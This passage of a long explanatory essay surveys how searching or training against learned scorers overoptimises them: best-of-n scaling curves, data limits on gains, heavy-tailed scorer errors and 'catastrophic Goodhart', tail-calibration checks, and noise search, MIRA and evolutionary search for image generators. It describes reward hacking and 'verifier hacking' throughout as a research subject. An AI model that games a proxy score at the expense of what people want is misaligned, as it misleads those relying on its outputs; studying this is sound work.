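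With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gold score of 1.25, where d = 2.5. This is a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 candidates. The gold score returns to 0 at d = 5, a divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion candidates. If a real scorer followed this curve, an experimenter would see the gains level off and perhaps begin to shrink, but would run out of money long before they vanished. Gans's example collapses much sooner because its flaw affects as many as 2% of the generator's outputs.

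Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is much stronger support for the formula than if they had fitted it afterwards. The small scorers' own scores rose roughly in proportion to d, but Gao and colleagues found no formula that fit them closely enough to extrapolate.

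Larger scorers were more robust to optimisation, with β falling smoothly as size increased under both methods. Gao and colleagues interpret this fall as a reduction in extremal failures. More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many different comparisons helped a lot.

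A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with. But the gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy and gold score was almost identical.

Many training methods include a KL penalty, which subtracts points as the generator moves away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping, making training settle at a smaller divergence without changing the gold score at any given divergence. The proxy score at a given divergence was higher with the penalty, so the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

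All these curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold score for a single prompt can change erratically as selection gets stronger. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 selected the correct answer, a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

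So the gold scorer gave the potholes a higher score than the sponge, which few people would do. A gold scorer is a model and makes errors, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any difference between its labels and what people want. Their experiment shows how the scores of a small model and a larger one diverge when outputs are optimised against the small one. It is good evidence that the rise and fall happens and can follow a regular curve, but it does not establish the n at which human preference would peak.

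### How much searching the data can support

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the search may use, the attainable gain in quality grows roughly like

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two sets the limit, so more searching doesn't help once K exceeds what the data can support, and more data doesn't help if the search selects only weakly.

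The rule comes from a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible responses, whose qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The M comparisons are the only information about quality, and they were collected without knowing which prompt would come up. Aouad and colleagues prove that no method can then gain more than

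σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K follows from a standard inequality. The original generator chooses without any information about quality, so the quality of its choice is a draw from the normal distribution. Shifting the choice by a divergence of K can raise its average quality by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

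M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data carry no information about any other response, so choosing one brings no gain on average. At best, a method finds the top response among those 2pM, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

For large M and K, a simple procedure comes within a factor of √2 of this ceiling. It compares each of about √(2M) responses with every other, ranks them, and chooses the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt. With 5,000 comparisons, for example, it can rank 100 responses completely. A similar result holds if the labels are noisy, because the procedure can rank responses by how many comparisons they win.

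The ceiling rises very slowly with more data. If σ is 1 and every response suits the prompt, 1,000 comparisons give a ceiling of 3.9, and a million raise it only to 5.4. Ban and colleagues saw a flattening as they added votes to their image scorer, which is consistent with this.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer. They trained scorers of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score reached with each scorer. For the smallest scorer, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself.

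But a curve in plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation. Across combinations of scorer size, label noise and selection method, the √log M curve explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. Log M fitted slightly better for the smallest scorer with noisy labels, though the difference was well within chance. With clean labels, √log M fitted better for the two larger scorers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

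Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K at about log(pM). With best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the number of candidates should grow with the number of relevant comparisons. The theory does not determine the exact number. For 10,000 comparisons, all relevant, the guaranteed gain stops growing at about 400 candidates, while the theoretical ceiling stops rising at about 54,000.

The formula also levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves turn down. In the simplified model, the scorer can be ideal, giving each response the average quality that the data imply, so extra selection at worst brings no gain. Real scorers extrapolate to outputs unlike any in their data, and may do so badly. The formula is therefore best understood as an upper limit on what people could gain from a search. It doesn't predict how much they lose if the search goes on too long. Aouad and colleagues leave testing the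 formula on human preferences to future work.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The reassuring result about noise depends on the scorer's errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Such errors are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. A scorer with heavy-tailed errors could be nearly right about most drawings and very wrong about a few.

Suppose half of a generator's outputs are poor, with quality 0, and half are good, with quality 1. The scorer adds an independent error to each output's quality. A poor output scores s if its error is s, while a good one needs an error of only s − 1. The chance that an output scoring s is good depends on how much more likely an error of s − 1 is than an error of s.

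| Distribution of errors | Chance of being good at a score of 3 | At a score of 6 | At a score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92% | 99.6% | Almost 100% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Cauchy (heavy-tailed) | 67% | 59% | 50.5% |

With normal errors, each extra point of error is much less likely than the one before, so only a good output could plausibly reach a very high score. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat fatter tails, each extra point of error is less likely by the same factor, and beyond a certain level a higher score gives no further information about the output's quality. With Cauchy errors, a score of 100 is almost certainly due to a large error, which is about as likely for a poor output as for a good one.

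Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that this pattern holds whenever quality is bounded and the errors are independent of it. As n grows, the average quality of the best-of-n pick approaches the maximum under normal errors and levels off under Laplace errors. Under heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to that of a random pick, so if selection helped at first, there must be a best n.

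That best n may be too large to observe. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues varied how heavy the tails of the score's errors were. Quality clearly rose and then fell when the tails were heaviest, however strongly score and quality were correlated. When the tails were heavy but much milder, quality only improved, even though the theory predicts an eventual decline there too. A stronger correlation between score and quality delayed the decline and made it smaller.

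Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality can erase everything selection gained, but in the long run only errors that depend on quality can push the results below average. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 for poor outputs and 0.5 for good ones. A score of 4 is then two standard deviations above the mean for a poor output but six for a good one, so nearly every output with that score is poor. In Gui and colleagues' simulations of this case, best-of-n ended up worse than random selection in some settings. In one of the settings where results declined, the scorer still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. Scorers of taste may plausibly have errors like this, since strange and broken images are rare in their training data.

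Heavy-tailed scores also make a limit on KL divergence a weaker safeguard. With such scores, a generator can raise its average score indefinitely while staying within any fixed KL limit, however small. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this 2024 result by Kwa and colleagues, who named the problem "catastrophic Goodhart".

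For example, suppose the original generator has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing an output that scores above a million. If training raises that chance to one in a thousand, the average score rises by at least about 1,000 points. The trained generator's divergence from the original is at most 0.001 × log(10¹²), or about 0.03, which looks tiny. If the high scores come from the scorer's errors, quality may not improve at all.

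Best-of-n is less exposed, because it can make any output at most n times as likely. Best-of-1,000 would find an output with a one-in-a-trillion chance per sample about once in a billion runs. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove a matching limit on how fast best-of-n can raise the average score for a broad family of heavy-tailed distributions. The limit applies only to the score, so it does not guarantee that the selected outputs are good.

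It is unclear how often real scorers have heavy tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that common open scorers often look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and they built artificial heavy-tailed scores for part of their experiments. Heavy tails could therefore explain a decline, but an experimenter would need to check for them in each case.

### The shape of the curve

A formula in Gui and colleagues' paper, based on earlier work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), explains how all these cases fit together. Rank a generator's possible outputs by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of the outputs at position u. The average quality of the winner is then

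quality at n = ∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

This formula is similar to the one for training in *Chasing the Tail*, but it does not require outputs of equal quality to get equal scores. The weight n uⁿ⁻¹ shifts towards the top percentiles as n grows, and at n = 64 about half of it lies above the 99th percentile.

Best-of-n depends only on how the scorer ranks the outputs, so an error that leaves the ranking intact doesn't change which output is picked. Wahi gives the simplest case, a scorer that adds the same constant to every output's score. A large gap between score and quality is therefore not evidence of harm by itself.

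Some scorer errors can even help training. Shang and colleagues prove that a generator may get stuck producing mediocre outputs if it initially produces them more often than the best ones. A scorer that wrongly gives the mediocre outputs low scores can prevent this.

According to Wahi, Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible shapes for the quality curve as n increases. Quality can improve steadily, as it does with independent normal noise; rise and then fall, as it does with Gans's exploit; decline immediately, as it would with a scorer that ranks everything backwards; or decline and then improve.

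A scorer would produce the last shape if it ranked the best tenth of outputs correctly at the top and reversed the order of the rest. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a random pick has an average quality of 0.50. Best-of-3 averages only 0.42, because its winner often comes from the reversed part. By n = 10, the winner usually comes from the top tenth, and the average is 0.65. An experimenter who tried only two or three candidates would wrongly conclude that the scorer was useless.

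The opposite flaw can be mild. If a scorer ranks everything correctly except that it reverses the best tenth, the average quality peaks at about 0.93 near n = 25 and then falls to 0.90, because the search ends up with the worst of the best tenth, which is still very good. The damage from a flaw at the top of the ranking depends on how bad the outputs there are, and in Gans's example they were the worst available.

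Gui and colleagues also prove that the quality curve cannot have more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, adding candidates never lowers average quality. If Q rises and then falls, as it does in the exploit example, the quality curve has at most one peak. It is then safe to stop at the first n where an extra candidate no longer helps, if the measurements are precise enough to detect that point.

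### Checking the top of the ranking

Gui and colleagues use the same idea as a test, which they call tail calibration. They take the outputs with the highest scores for each prompt, measure their average true quality, and subtract the average quality of all the outputs. If the result is negative, the top-scoring outputs are worse on average than outputs picked at random.

The share of top-scoring outputs to check depends on n. A flaw that affects only the top 0.1% of outputs can change the winner at most 1% of the time when n = 10, but about 63% of the time when n = 1,000. In Gans's example, the top 2% of outputs are 0.343 worse than average, but the top 12.5% are 0.077 better because good outputs outnumber the exploits. Checking only the top 12.5% would therefore miss the problem.

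The main test used existing collections of 32 answers per prompt. The prompts had checkable solutions and covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. The test applied 13 learned scorers to each of these five tasks, giving 65 combinations. In six of them, all in programming, the four highest-scoring answers to each prompt were on average worse than the rest.

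Only one combination showed a statistically clear rise and fall. With Eurus-RM-7B as the scorer, correctness peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three other scorers, correctness fell from the first extra candidate and was down 7.6 to 17.1 points by n = 32. One of these scorers had 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the problem.

A separate experiment shows that changing a scorer's input can cause correctness to decline. Gui and colleagues gave a scorer called Tulu 256 candidate answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. They found no clear decline when the input included the question. When it contained only the answer, correctness peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by n = 256. The unfamiliar format, rather than the missing question, may have been responsible, because the decline was no longer clear when they restored the usual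 chat format but masked the question.

Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as informative as tail calibration. Gui and colleagues checked how well each measure predicted where a limit on n would improve results on held-out prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, tail calibration scored 0.983 and ranking accuracy 0.972, a difference that could be due to chance. Gans built a scorer that had high accuracy overall but did very badly among its highest scores. Among these real scorers, though, the ones that did badly there mostly had poor accuracy overall. Tail calibration has the advantage of also indicating the n at which problems begin.

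These tests rely on an answer key. Drawings and short texts don't have one, so people would have to judge the highest-scoring outputs from a pool at least as large as the planned search. A pool of 32 can reveal a flaw in the top few percent of outputs, but it gives no assurance about best-of-1,000 selection.

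## Sampling and local search against a scorer

People who use an image generator often can't retrain it, but they can search through its outputs. Most experiments with this kind of search use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The model starts from pure noise, a long list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and turns it into an image over a few dozen steps, guided by the prompt. If these steps add no further randomness, the same prompt and starting noise always give the same image.

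Some starting noise leads to better images than other noise. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore use a scorer to search for good noise, without changing the generator's weights.

### Four ways to search the noise

Random search is best-of-n applied to the starting noise. Every candidate is an ordinary output of the generator.

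Zero-order search starts from a random noise, called the pivot. It picks a few other noises at a fixed distance from the pivot, generates an image from each, and makes the noise whose image scores highest the new pivot. It repeats these steps for as many rounds as the budget allows. The search is called zero-order because it uses only the scores and not their gradient, which would show how the score responds to small changes in the noise.

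Search over paths branches while the images are still unfinished:

1. Start from several noises and remove only part of the noise from each.
2. Make several copies of each unfinished image and add different fresh noise to each copy.
3. Denoise the copies to a point slightly further along than before, score them, and keep the best.
4. Repeat until the images are finished, then keep the one with the highest score.

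Scorers can't rate a half-noisy image reliably, so at each branch the generator quickly estimates the finished image, and the scorer rates that estimate.

Gradient search works backwards through the scorer and all the denoising steps to calculate how each number in the noise affects the score, then changes all the numbers at once in the direction that raises it. Ma and colleagues estimate that each step takes about three times as much computation as it would without the gradient. They compared gradient search with zero-order search on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Gradient search improved faster at first, but showed no clear advantage with more computation.

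### Selecting from 96 images

The main test used FLUX.1-dev, an open diffusion model with 12 billion parameters, on the 200 prompts of the DrawBench benchmark. The search was limited to 2,880 passes through the denoising network per prompt. Each image takes 30 passes, so random search chose from 96 images.

Ma and colleagues repeated the search with the LAION aesthetic predictor, CLIP similarity, ImageReward and an ensemble of all three. They also had Gemini 1.5 Flash give the selected images marks out of 100, based on accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance.

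| Scorer used for selection | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Gemini's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIP | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting images by either their aesthetic score or their CLIP score lowered the other score. The researchers call this "verifier hacking". They suggest that the aesthetic predictor favours highly stylised images that stray from the prompt, while CLIP favours images that match the prompt at the expense of visual quality.

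However, the losses were small, and Gemini still rated the selected images higher than the unselected ones. If Gemini's ratings track human preference, the search was improving one quality at the expense of another and had not reached overoptimisation.

The ensemble ranks the 96 candidates separately by each scorer and keeps the image with the best average rank. An image that comes 1st for aesthetics but 60th and 80th on the other two averages 47th, and loses to one that comes 20th on all three. Ranks also limit how much a single faulty scorer can contribute, because even an extremely high aesthetic score counts only as first place.

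The ensemble got the highest mark from Gemini, a model that may share some of the scorers' preferences. No people judged the images. In a search with 64 candidates, Gemini's mark for originality rose from 67.6 to 75.4 and its mark for accuracy from 89.4 to 93.8. Visual quality rose only from 93.0 to 93.6, and consistency did not change. People might weigh these qualities differently.

Adding the wrong scorer can also make an ensemble worse. Ma and colleagues selected from 64 images per prompt on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that checks whether images show the right colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers of objects. Choosing by the aesthetic predictor lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58, while choosing by ImageReward raised it to 0.74. ImageReward alone beat the ensemble in all six categories, and they attribute the ensemble's lower scores to its inclusion of the aesthetic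 predictor.

This evaluation also used other models. A version of BLIP scored colour, shape and texture, which could have helped ImageReward because it is built on BLIP. But ImageReward also led on positions and counting, where the scores came from an unrelated object detector.

### Do small steps reduce exploitation?

Ma and colleagues argue that random search quickly overfits to a scorer's biases because it can pick noise from anywhere. Zero-order search and search over paths make small changes to existing candidates, which should reduce this risk.

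Their ImageNet results support the argument in one respect. They generated 50,000 images, using a classifier's confidence in the requested class as the score. As random search considered more candidates, individual images looked increasingly like real photographs, but the set became less varied. A search for "husky" presumably finds the most recognisable husky every time. Zero-order search reduced this problem because each search began at its own random pivot and stayed nearby.

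This benefit depended on small steps, because with larger ones zero-order search also lost variety after about 1,000 evaluations. A person who sees one image at a time wouldn't notice the loss, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would like each image less.

On DrawBench, where the measures apply to single images, random search scored highest on whichever scorer guided the search, as expected of a method that adapts quickly to a scorer. But Gemini also rated its images 0.1 to 1.3 points higher than those from both local methods, with all four scorers. When CLIP guided the search, the aesthetic score fell by 0.11 with random search and by 0.07 or 0.08 with the local methods. The local methods also gained slightly less on CLIP, so they seem to have done less harm mainly because they searched less effectively.

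A local search that takes small steps can still over-optimise the score if it takes enough of them. Suppose that each round of an ideal local search moved to the better half of the remaining images. After 40 rounds it would reach the best trillionth of the generator's outputs, which random search would need about a trillion samples to find. The local search on DrawBench tried two neighbours per round for 48 rounds, yet it did not match the best of 96 random images. It was therefore safe because it optimised poorly, and a better local search would not necessarily be safe.

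### How a frozen generator limits the damage

Random search can return only what the generator already produces and, like any best-of-n selection, seldom finds a very rare flaw. Ma and colleagues make a similar point by contrasting their results with fine-tuning, which can make a generator produce nearly the same high-scoring image every time.

Freezing the generator protects only against rare flaws. In Gans's example, a flaw in 2% of outputs was enough to spoil most best-of-100 searches. Freezing also doesn't correct flaws that the generator shares with the scorer, such as a bias towards glossy, stylised pictures.

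A search can also raise a score further when the generator's outputs vary more. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, ran similar searches on the same prompts with a different type of generator. The generator, Infinity-2B, builds an image in 13 stages from coarse to fine, each depending on the ones before it. Selecting the best of 54 random images raised the aesthetic score by 0.86, compared with 0.59 for 96 images from FLUX. The CLIP score fell by 0.03, compared with 0.02. One plausible reason for these larger changes is that Infinity's outputs are more varied.

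Generating in stages also allows beam search, which keeps a few promising unfinished images. The largest search kept three. At each stage it tried 10 continuations of each one, completed all 30 images, scored them, and continued from the best three. This produced 390 images over 13 stages, but reusing the early stages cut the computation to about half that of generating 390 images separately.

Beam search raised the aesthetic score from 6.06 to 7.75, while the best of 390 random images reached 7.19. Riise and colleagues found that the score from random search grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, at least up to 500. If that trend continued, random search would need over 20,000 images to reach 7.75.

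Although beam search selected much more strongly, the CLIP score fell to 0.67 with both methods. ImageReward fell from 0.94 to 0.87 with random search but ended at 0.95 with beam search. By these two scores, the more powerful search did no additional harm, but nobody asked people to compare the results. The reason may be that beam search still built every image from continuations the generator had proposed.

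### Gradient search and the missing fly

A gradient search calculates which noise would score well, so it may find noise of a kind that random sampling would almost never draw.

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, used an existing method, direct noise optimisation, to raise the aesthetic score of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. For the prompt "generate an image of a fly", the result had a high score but did not show a fly. The aesthetic predictor does not take the prompt as input, so leaving out the fly did not lower the score. In ordinary sampling the generator's training keeps the fly in the picture, but the optimised noise overrode that effect.

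Simpler goals make the failure easier to see. When Zhai and colleagues optimised for darkness, the image turned almost completely black and the white cat in the prompt disappeared. When they optimised for a small file size, the requested blue pig faded into a nearly blank picture.

Across 45 prompts naming animals, noise optimisation raised the average aesthetic score from 5.37 to 9.04, while the best of 50 random images averaged 6.11. The averages for best-of-30, best-of-40 and best-of-50 fit a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.33, which puts 9.04 roughly 11 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores stayed normal that far out, random search would need around 10²⁸ images to find one scoring 9.04. The exact number is unreliable because the fit uses at most 50 images per prompt, but random search clearly could not have reached 9.04.

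The version of noise optimisation in these tests already restricted how far the noise could move, and this wasn't enough. Zhai and colleagues explain why with a toy generator in which every step multiplies the current value by θ and adds noise with standard deviation σ. If θ is above 1 and there are many steps, two starting points that differ by δ lead to outputs with a KL divergence of about

(θ² − 1) δ² / (2σ²)

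For example, with θ = 3 and σ = 0.1, a difference of only 0.1 gives a divergence of 4, while the usual formula gives at most 3.6 for best-of-96. Real generators are far more complicated, but they can also turn nearly identical noise into very different images.

### MIRA

The remedy that Zhai and colleagues propose, MIRA, penalises changes in the output rather than in the noise. It looks for noise that minimises

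loss = −score + β × KL(images from the new noise ‖ images from the original noise)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody can compute this KL divergence exactly for images, so MIRA estimates it from the generator's denoising calculations. It adds up a quantity over all the steps, once for the original noise and once for the new noise, and uses the difference between the two totals. Two very different images could in principle have equal totals, so the penalty is only a rough guide to how much the output has changed. The researchers leave a formal analysis of its accuracy to future work.

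In practice, MIRA greatly restricted the search. Its images averaged an aesthetic score of 5.65, a gain only 8% as large as that from noise optimisation. Their CLIP score was 26.0, compared with 23.0 for noise optimisation (these scores are on a different scale from the earlier ones). On a separate measure of distance from the generator's ordinary images, MIRA scored 0.063 and noise optimisation 0.281.

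When the goal was darkness, MIRA kept 84% of the gain. β differed between the two goals, which may account for part of the contrast. But a cat can still look like a cat in a dark picture, whereas an aesthetic score of 9 may be possible only in images that the generator would not normally make.

Zhai and colleagues asked 100 anonymous volunteers which of two images they would rather receive for a given prompt. The images appeared in random order, and an answer of "both" or "neither" counted as half a vote for each. The volunteers preferred MIRA to noise optimisation 80.3% of the time. They preferred it only 55.8% of the time in a second study, which used the newer generator SDXL and optimised for HPSv2 instead of the aesthetic score. In a third study, with a fast one-step version of SDXL, they preferred MIRA to another noise-optimisation method 63.4% of the time.

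The first study shows that people can strongly prefer images whose aesthetic score is more than three points lower. But the volunteers did not compare either method's images with unoptimised ones, so we cannot tell from their votes whether noise optimisation made images worse than the originals or whether MIRA made them better. The researchers relied on GPT-4o for that comparison.

| Method | Average aesthetic score | Wins against unoptimised images, according to GPT-4o |
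|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50 | 6.11 | 56% |
| Noise optimisation | 9.04 | 42% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 60% |

With 45 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so none clearly differs from 50%. GPT-4o was also instructed to avoid oversaturated and over-sharpened images, which noise optimisation typically produces. The order of the methods fits the human votes, but the evidence that noise optimisation made the images worse than the originals is suggestive at best.

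It's also unclear whether MIRA is worth the time it takes. By the same normal fit, the best of three random images would match its aesthetic score, and MIRA takes about five minutes per image, while best-of-50 takes less than two. GPT-4o preferred MIRA to best-of-50 in 62% of comparisons in one test, but in 53% when both methods had the same amount of time. Under the same time limit, MIRA lost to a method that searches with a population of images, winning only 38% of comparisons.

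Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, describe another way to keep a gradient search within bounds. After each gradient step, the search adds some noise back and lets the generator denoise the image again, which pulls it towards the generator's usual outputs. They prove that with infinitely many denoising steps, this method aims to produce images with probability proportional to

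(generator's probability) × (score)^λ

where λ sets the selection pressure. An image that the generator would never make has a probability of zero, whatever its score. One that it makes very rarely can still become common if its score is high enough.

### Drawing without a trained generator

Some drawing programs remove this constraint by directly adjusting the positions and colours of the curves in a vector drawing. The program renders the drawing, uses a model such as CLIP to score how well it matches the prompt, and uses the gradient of that score to adjust the curves. The results can look good, though the shapes often overlap in ways that make them hard to edit.

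A noise search produces images through a network trained on a vast number of images, so strange results are usually rare. A free search over curves has nothing to make strange arrangements less likely than sensible ones. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, images with small changes that cause a network to give a wrong answer. Similarly, with enough free curves, a search could add marks that raise the score but that a person would see as clutter or not notice at all.

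A program with only a few adjustable parameters gives the search fewer ways to game the scorer, because it can't place marks freely. The search can still exploit any shortcut that those parameters allow. The line-drawing program in Krol and McCormack's experiment could vary the density of its lines, and the search made the drawings too dense.

### Choosing scorers for a search

Which scorer works best depends partly on what the prompts ask for. Riise and colleagues compared ImageReward with LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, by having each choose the best of 195 images. Both improved colours, shapes and textures, and ImageReward was slightly better at all three. For the positions of objects, an object detector scored unselected images 0.26, ImageReward's choices 0.27 and LLaVA-OneVision's choices 0.36.

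LLaVA-OneVision, the larger model, takes about half a second to score an image, while ImageReward takes 25 milliseconds. Generating an image takes 0.8 seconds, so using LLaVA-OneVision increases the time of a random search by more than half. The extra time is acceptable if the prompts depend on where objects are, since ImageReward barely helps the search with such prompts.

More varied candidates don't make up for a scorer's weaknesses. Making Infinity's outputs more random slightly improved beam search with ImageReward at counting objects, from 0.62 to 0.64, but lowered its score for positions from 0.30 to 0.29. Both changes are small, but they are what one would expect if extra candidates help only when the scorer scores the good ones higher.

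Using two scorers in turn can also make exploitation harder. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this by using a classifier's gradient to steer a generator that takes no prompt towards a chosen ImageNet class. Either the same classifier or a second one then picked the best of eight images. A third classifier, which took no part in the search, recognised the intended class in 35.8% of images when one classifier did both the steering and the picking, and in 49.2% when the second classifier did the picking.

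This is probably because images that fool one classifier don't always fool another, even though the two used in the search were similar models that differed mainly in image resolution. The test covered only two classes and measured recognisability, so it doesn't establish that pairing two scorers of taste would work as well.

### Cheap previews

When the scorer is small, generating candidates takes most of the search time, so a quick preview of each image could save a lot of computation. Makers of diffusion models often release a distilled version, a copy trained to produce an image in one to four steps instead of 28 to 50. Kim and Lee (2026), in *ProxySearch*, tested whether a distilled model ranks starting noises in the same order as the full model. For each of 100 prompts, they generated images from 32 noises with both models, scored the images, and compared the two rankings.

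The rankings agreed well for simple properties such as brightness, where the correlation was as high as 0.80. For CLIP, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, it was never above 0.12. Using four steps instead of one barely helped. The two models produce different images from the same noise, and apparently overall brightness carries over but the features these scorers reward do not. A search that discarded candidates by a preview's aesthetic score would discard them almost at random.

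Brightness seems to be settled very early. On another set of prompts, the ranking of images by brightness after a single step of the full Stable Diffusion 3.5 model nearly matched their final ranking, with a correlation of 0.91.

Kim and Lee use previews only for properties like these. The user sets a target for brightness and contrast, and the distilled model makes 64 previews. The full model then generates images from the eight noises whose previews came closest to the target, and the user keeps the image that scores highest on a scorer of their choice. Compared with choosing from eight random noises, this reduced the average distance from the target by 21 to 23%, depending on the scorer, and left the chosen image's score about the same. It needed 16% more denoising steps.

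Human annotators saw pairs of images along with the prompt and the look the user had requested, and chose the ProxySearch image over the one from ordinary search in 71.7% of 600 judgements. The researchers used only pairs in which ProxySearch had moved the image towards the requested look, so the result measures whether people notice and value the shift when it occurs. They did for dark, warm and cool looks, with win rates of 82 to 88%, but the win rate for bright, high-contrast images was 48%.

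In a smaller test where nobody mentioned a particular look, people chose the ProxySearch image in 88 of 180 judgements, no better than chance. Hitting a brightness target therefore matters to people who asked for it, but does not seem to make an image more appealing in general.

The method might also reduce exploitation of the scorer. When a scorer rewards brightness or contrast, a search will tend to keep increasing them. Fixing a target for these properties beforehand would limit this, because every image that reaches the scorer would already be close to the target. Kim and Lee did not test whether this reduces exploitation, and it could work only for shortcuts that someone has already identified and can measure.

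## Evolutionary search against a scorer

Unlike best-of-n, which stops after picking the highest-scoring candidate, an evolutionary search uses the highest-scoring candidates to make the next batch. A feature that raises the score can therefore become more common every round, whether or not people like it.

### One generation

Krol and McCormack used a typical evolutionary search. Their program draws each picture from 17 numbers, and the search changes these numbers rather than the picture itself. With the default settings, one generation works like this:

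1. The program starts with a population of 26 drawings.
2. A scorer rates or ranks them. The result is each drawing's fitness.
3. To choose a parent, the program picks two or three drawings at random and takes the one with the highest rank. This is tournament selection.
4. Crossover combines two parents. Each number in the child is a weighted average of the parents' numbers, with more weight on the fitter parent. If the fitter parent has a value of 0.8, the other has 0.6, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the child gets 0.74.
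5. Mutation gives each of the child's numbers a 10% chance of a small random change, so 1.7 numbers change on average.
6. Elitism lets the best tenth of the old drawings compete with the children for a place in the next population.

Small scorer errors add up over the generations if they lean in one direction. Suppose that half of a large population is dense and half is sparse, that people like both equally, and that the scorer picks the dense drawing in 55% of mixed pairs. If every parent is the winner of a tournament of two, and children resemble their parents, then a share p of dense drawings becomes

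p + 0.1 × p × (1 − p)

in the next generation. One round raises the share only from 50% to 52.5%, but it reaches 73% after 10 rounds and 89% after 20. Errors with no pattern would favour dense drawings in some pairs and sparse ones in others, and the balance would hardly move.

Elitism can also preserve a single scoring error. If a scorer always gives the same drawing the same score, an overrated drawing stays in the population and keeps producing offspring until another drawing outscores it.

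### From human selection to automatic fitness

In early evolutionary art, such as the systems Takagi surveyed, people chose the parents of each new generation. To save this labour, programmers wrote scoring rules. Krol and McCormack cite a 2020 system for typographic posters that rated legibility, fit with the text's meaning, and appearance, with appearance scored as the average of five measured attributes. Other researchers used complexity as a stand-in for appeal, but a 2022 study that McCormack co-wrote found that no single measure of complexity worked best in every case.

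Learned scorers came next, and then general models that follow instructions in words. In *Evolution & Foundation*, such a model guides a program that grows three-dimensional organic forms, mostly by choosing between two forms at a time. The program saves the model's stated reasons for every generation. An artist who dislikes the final forms can look back through these reasons for the point where the choices went wrong, although they may not be what determined the choices.

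### A line-drawing program and its artist

Krol and McCormack's program imitates a harmonograph, a 19th-century machine that draws with swinging pendulums. The artist who developed the program had already exhibited and sold work made with it.

To test how well scorers matched the artist's taste, the researchers assembled 100 drawings. Some were made with random settings, but these often give poor results, so others were hand-picked. The artist compared 1,500 pairs, and the researchers used the choices to rank the drawings with Glicko, a rating system for competitive games. When a drawing wins a comparison, its rating rises by an amount that depends on its opponent's rating and how uncertain both ratings are.

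Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, then compared all 4,950 pairs of drawings. The artist wrote its prompt, which asked it to judge as an experienced art critic. CLIP-IQA scored each drawing separately, using the prompts "Good Design" and "Bad Design". The last three columns of the table show how many drawings each judge's top 5, 10 and 20 shared with the artist's. These counts were calculated from the published overlap scores.

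| Judge | Rank correlation with the artist | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.79 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
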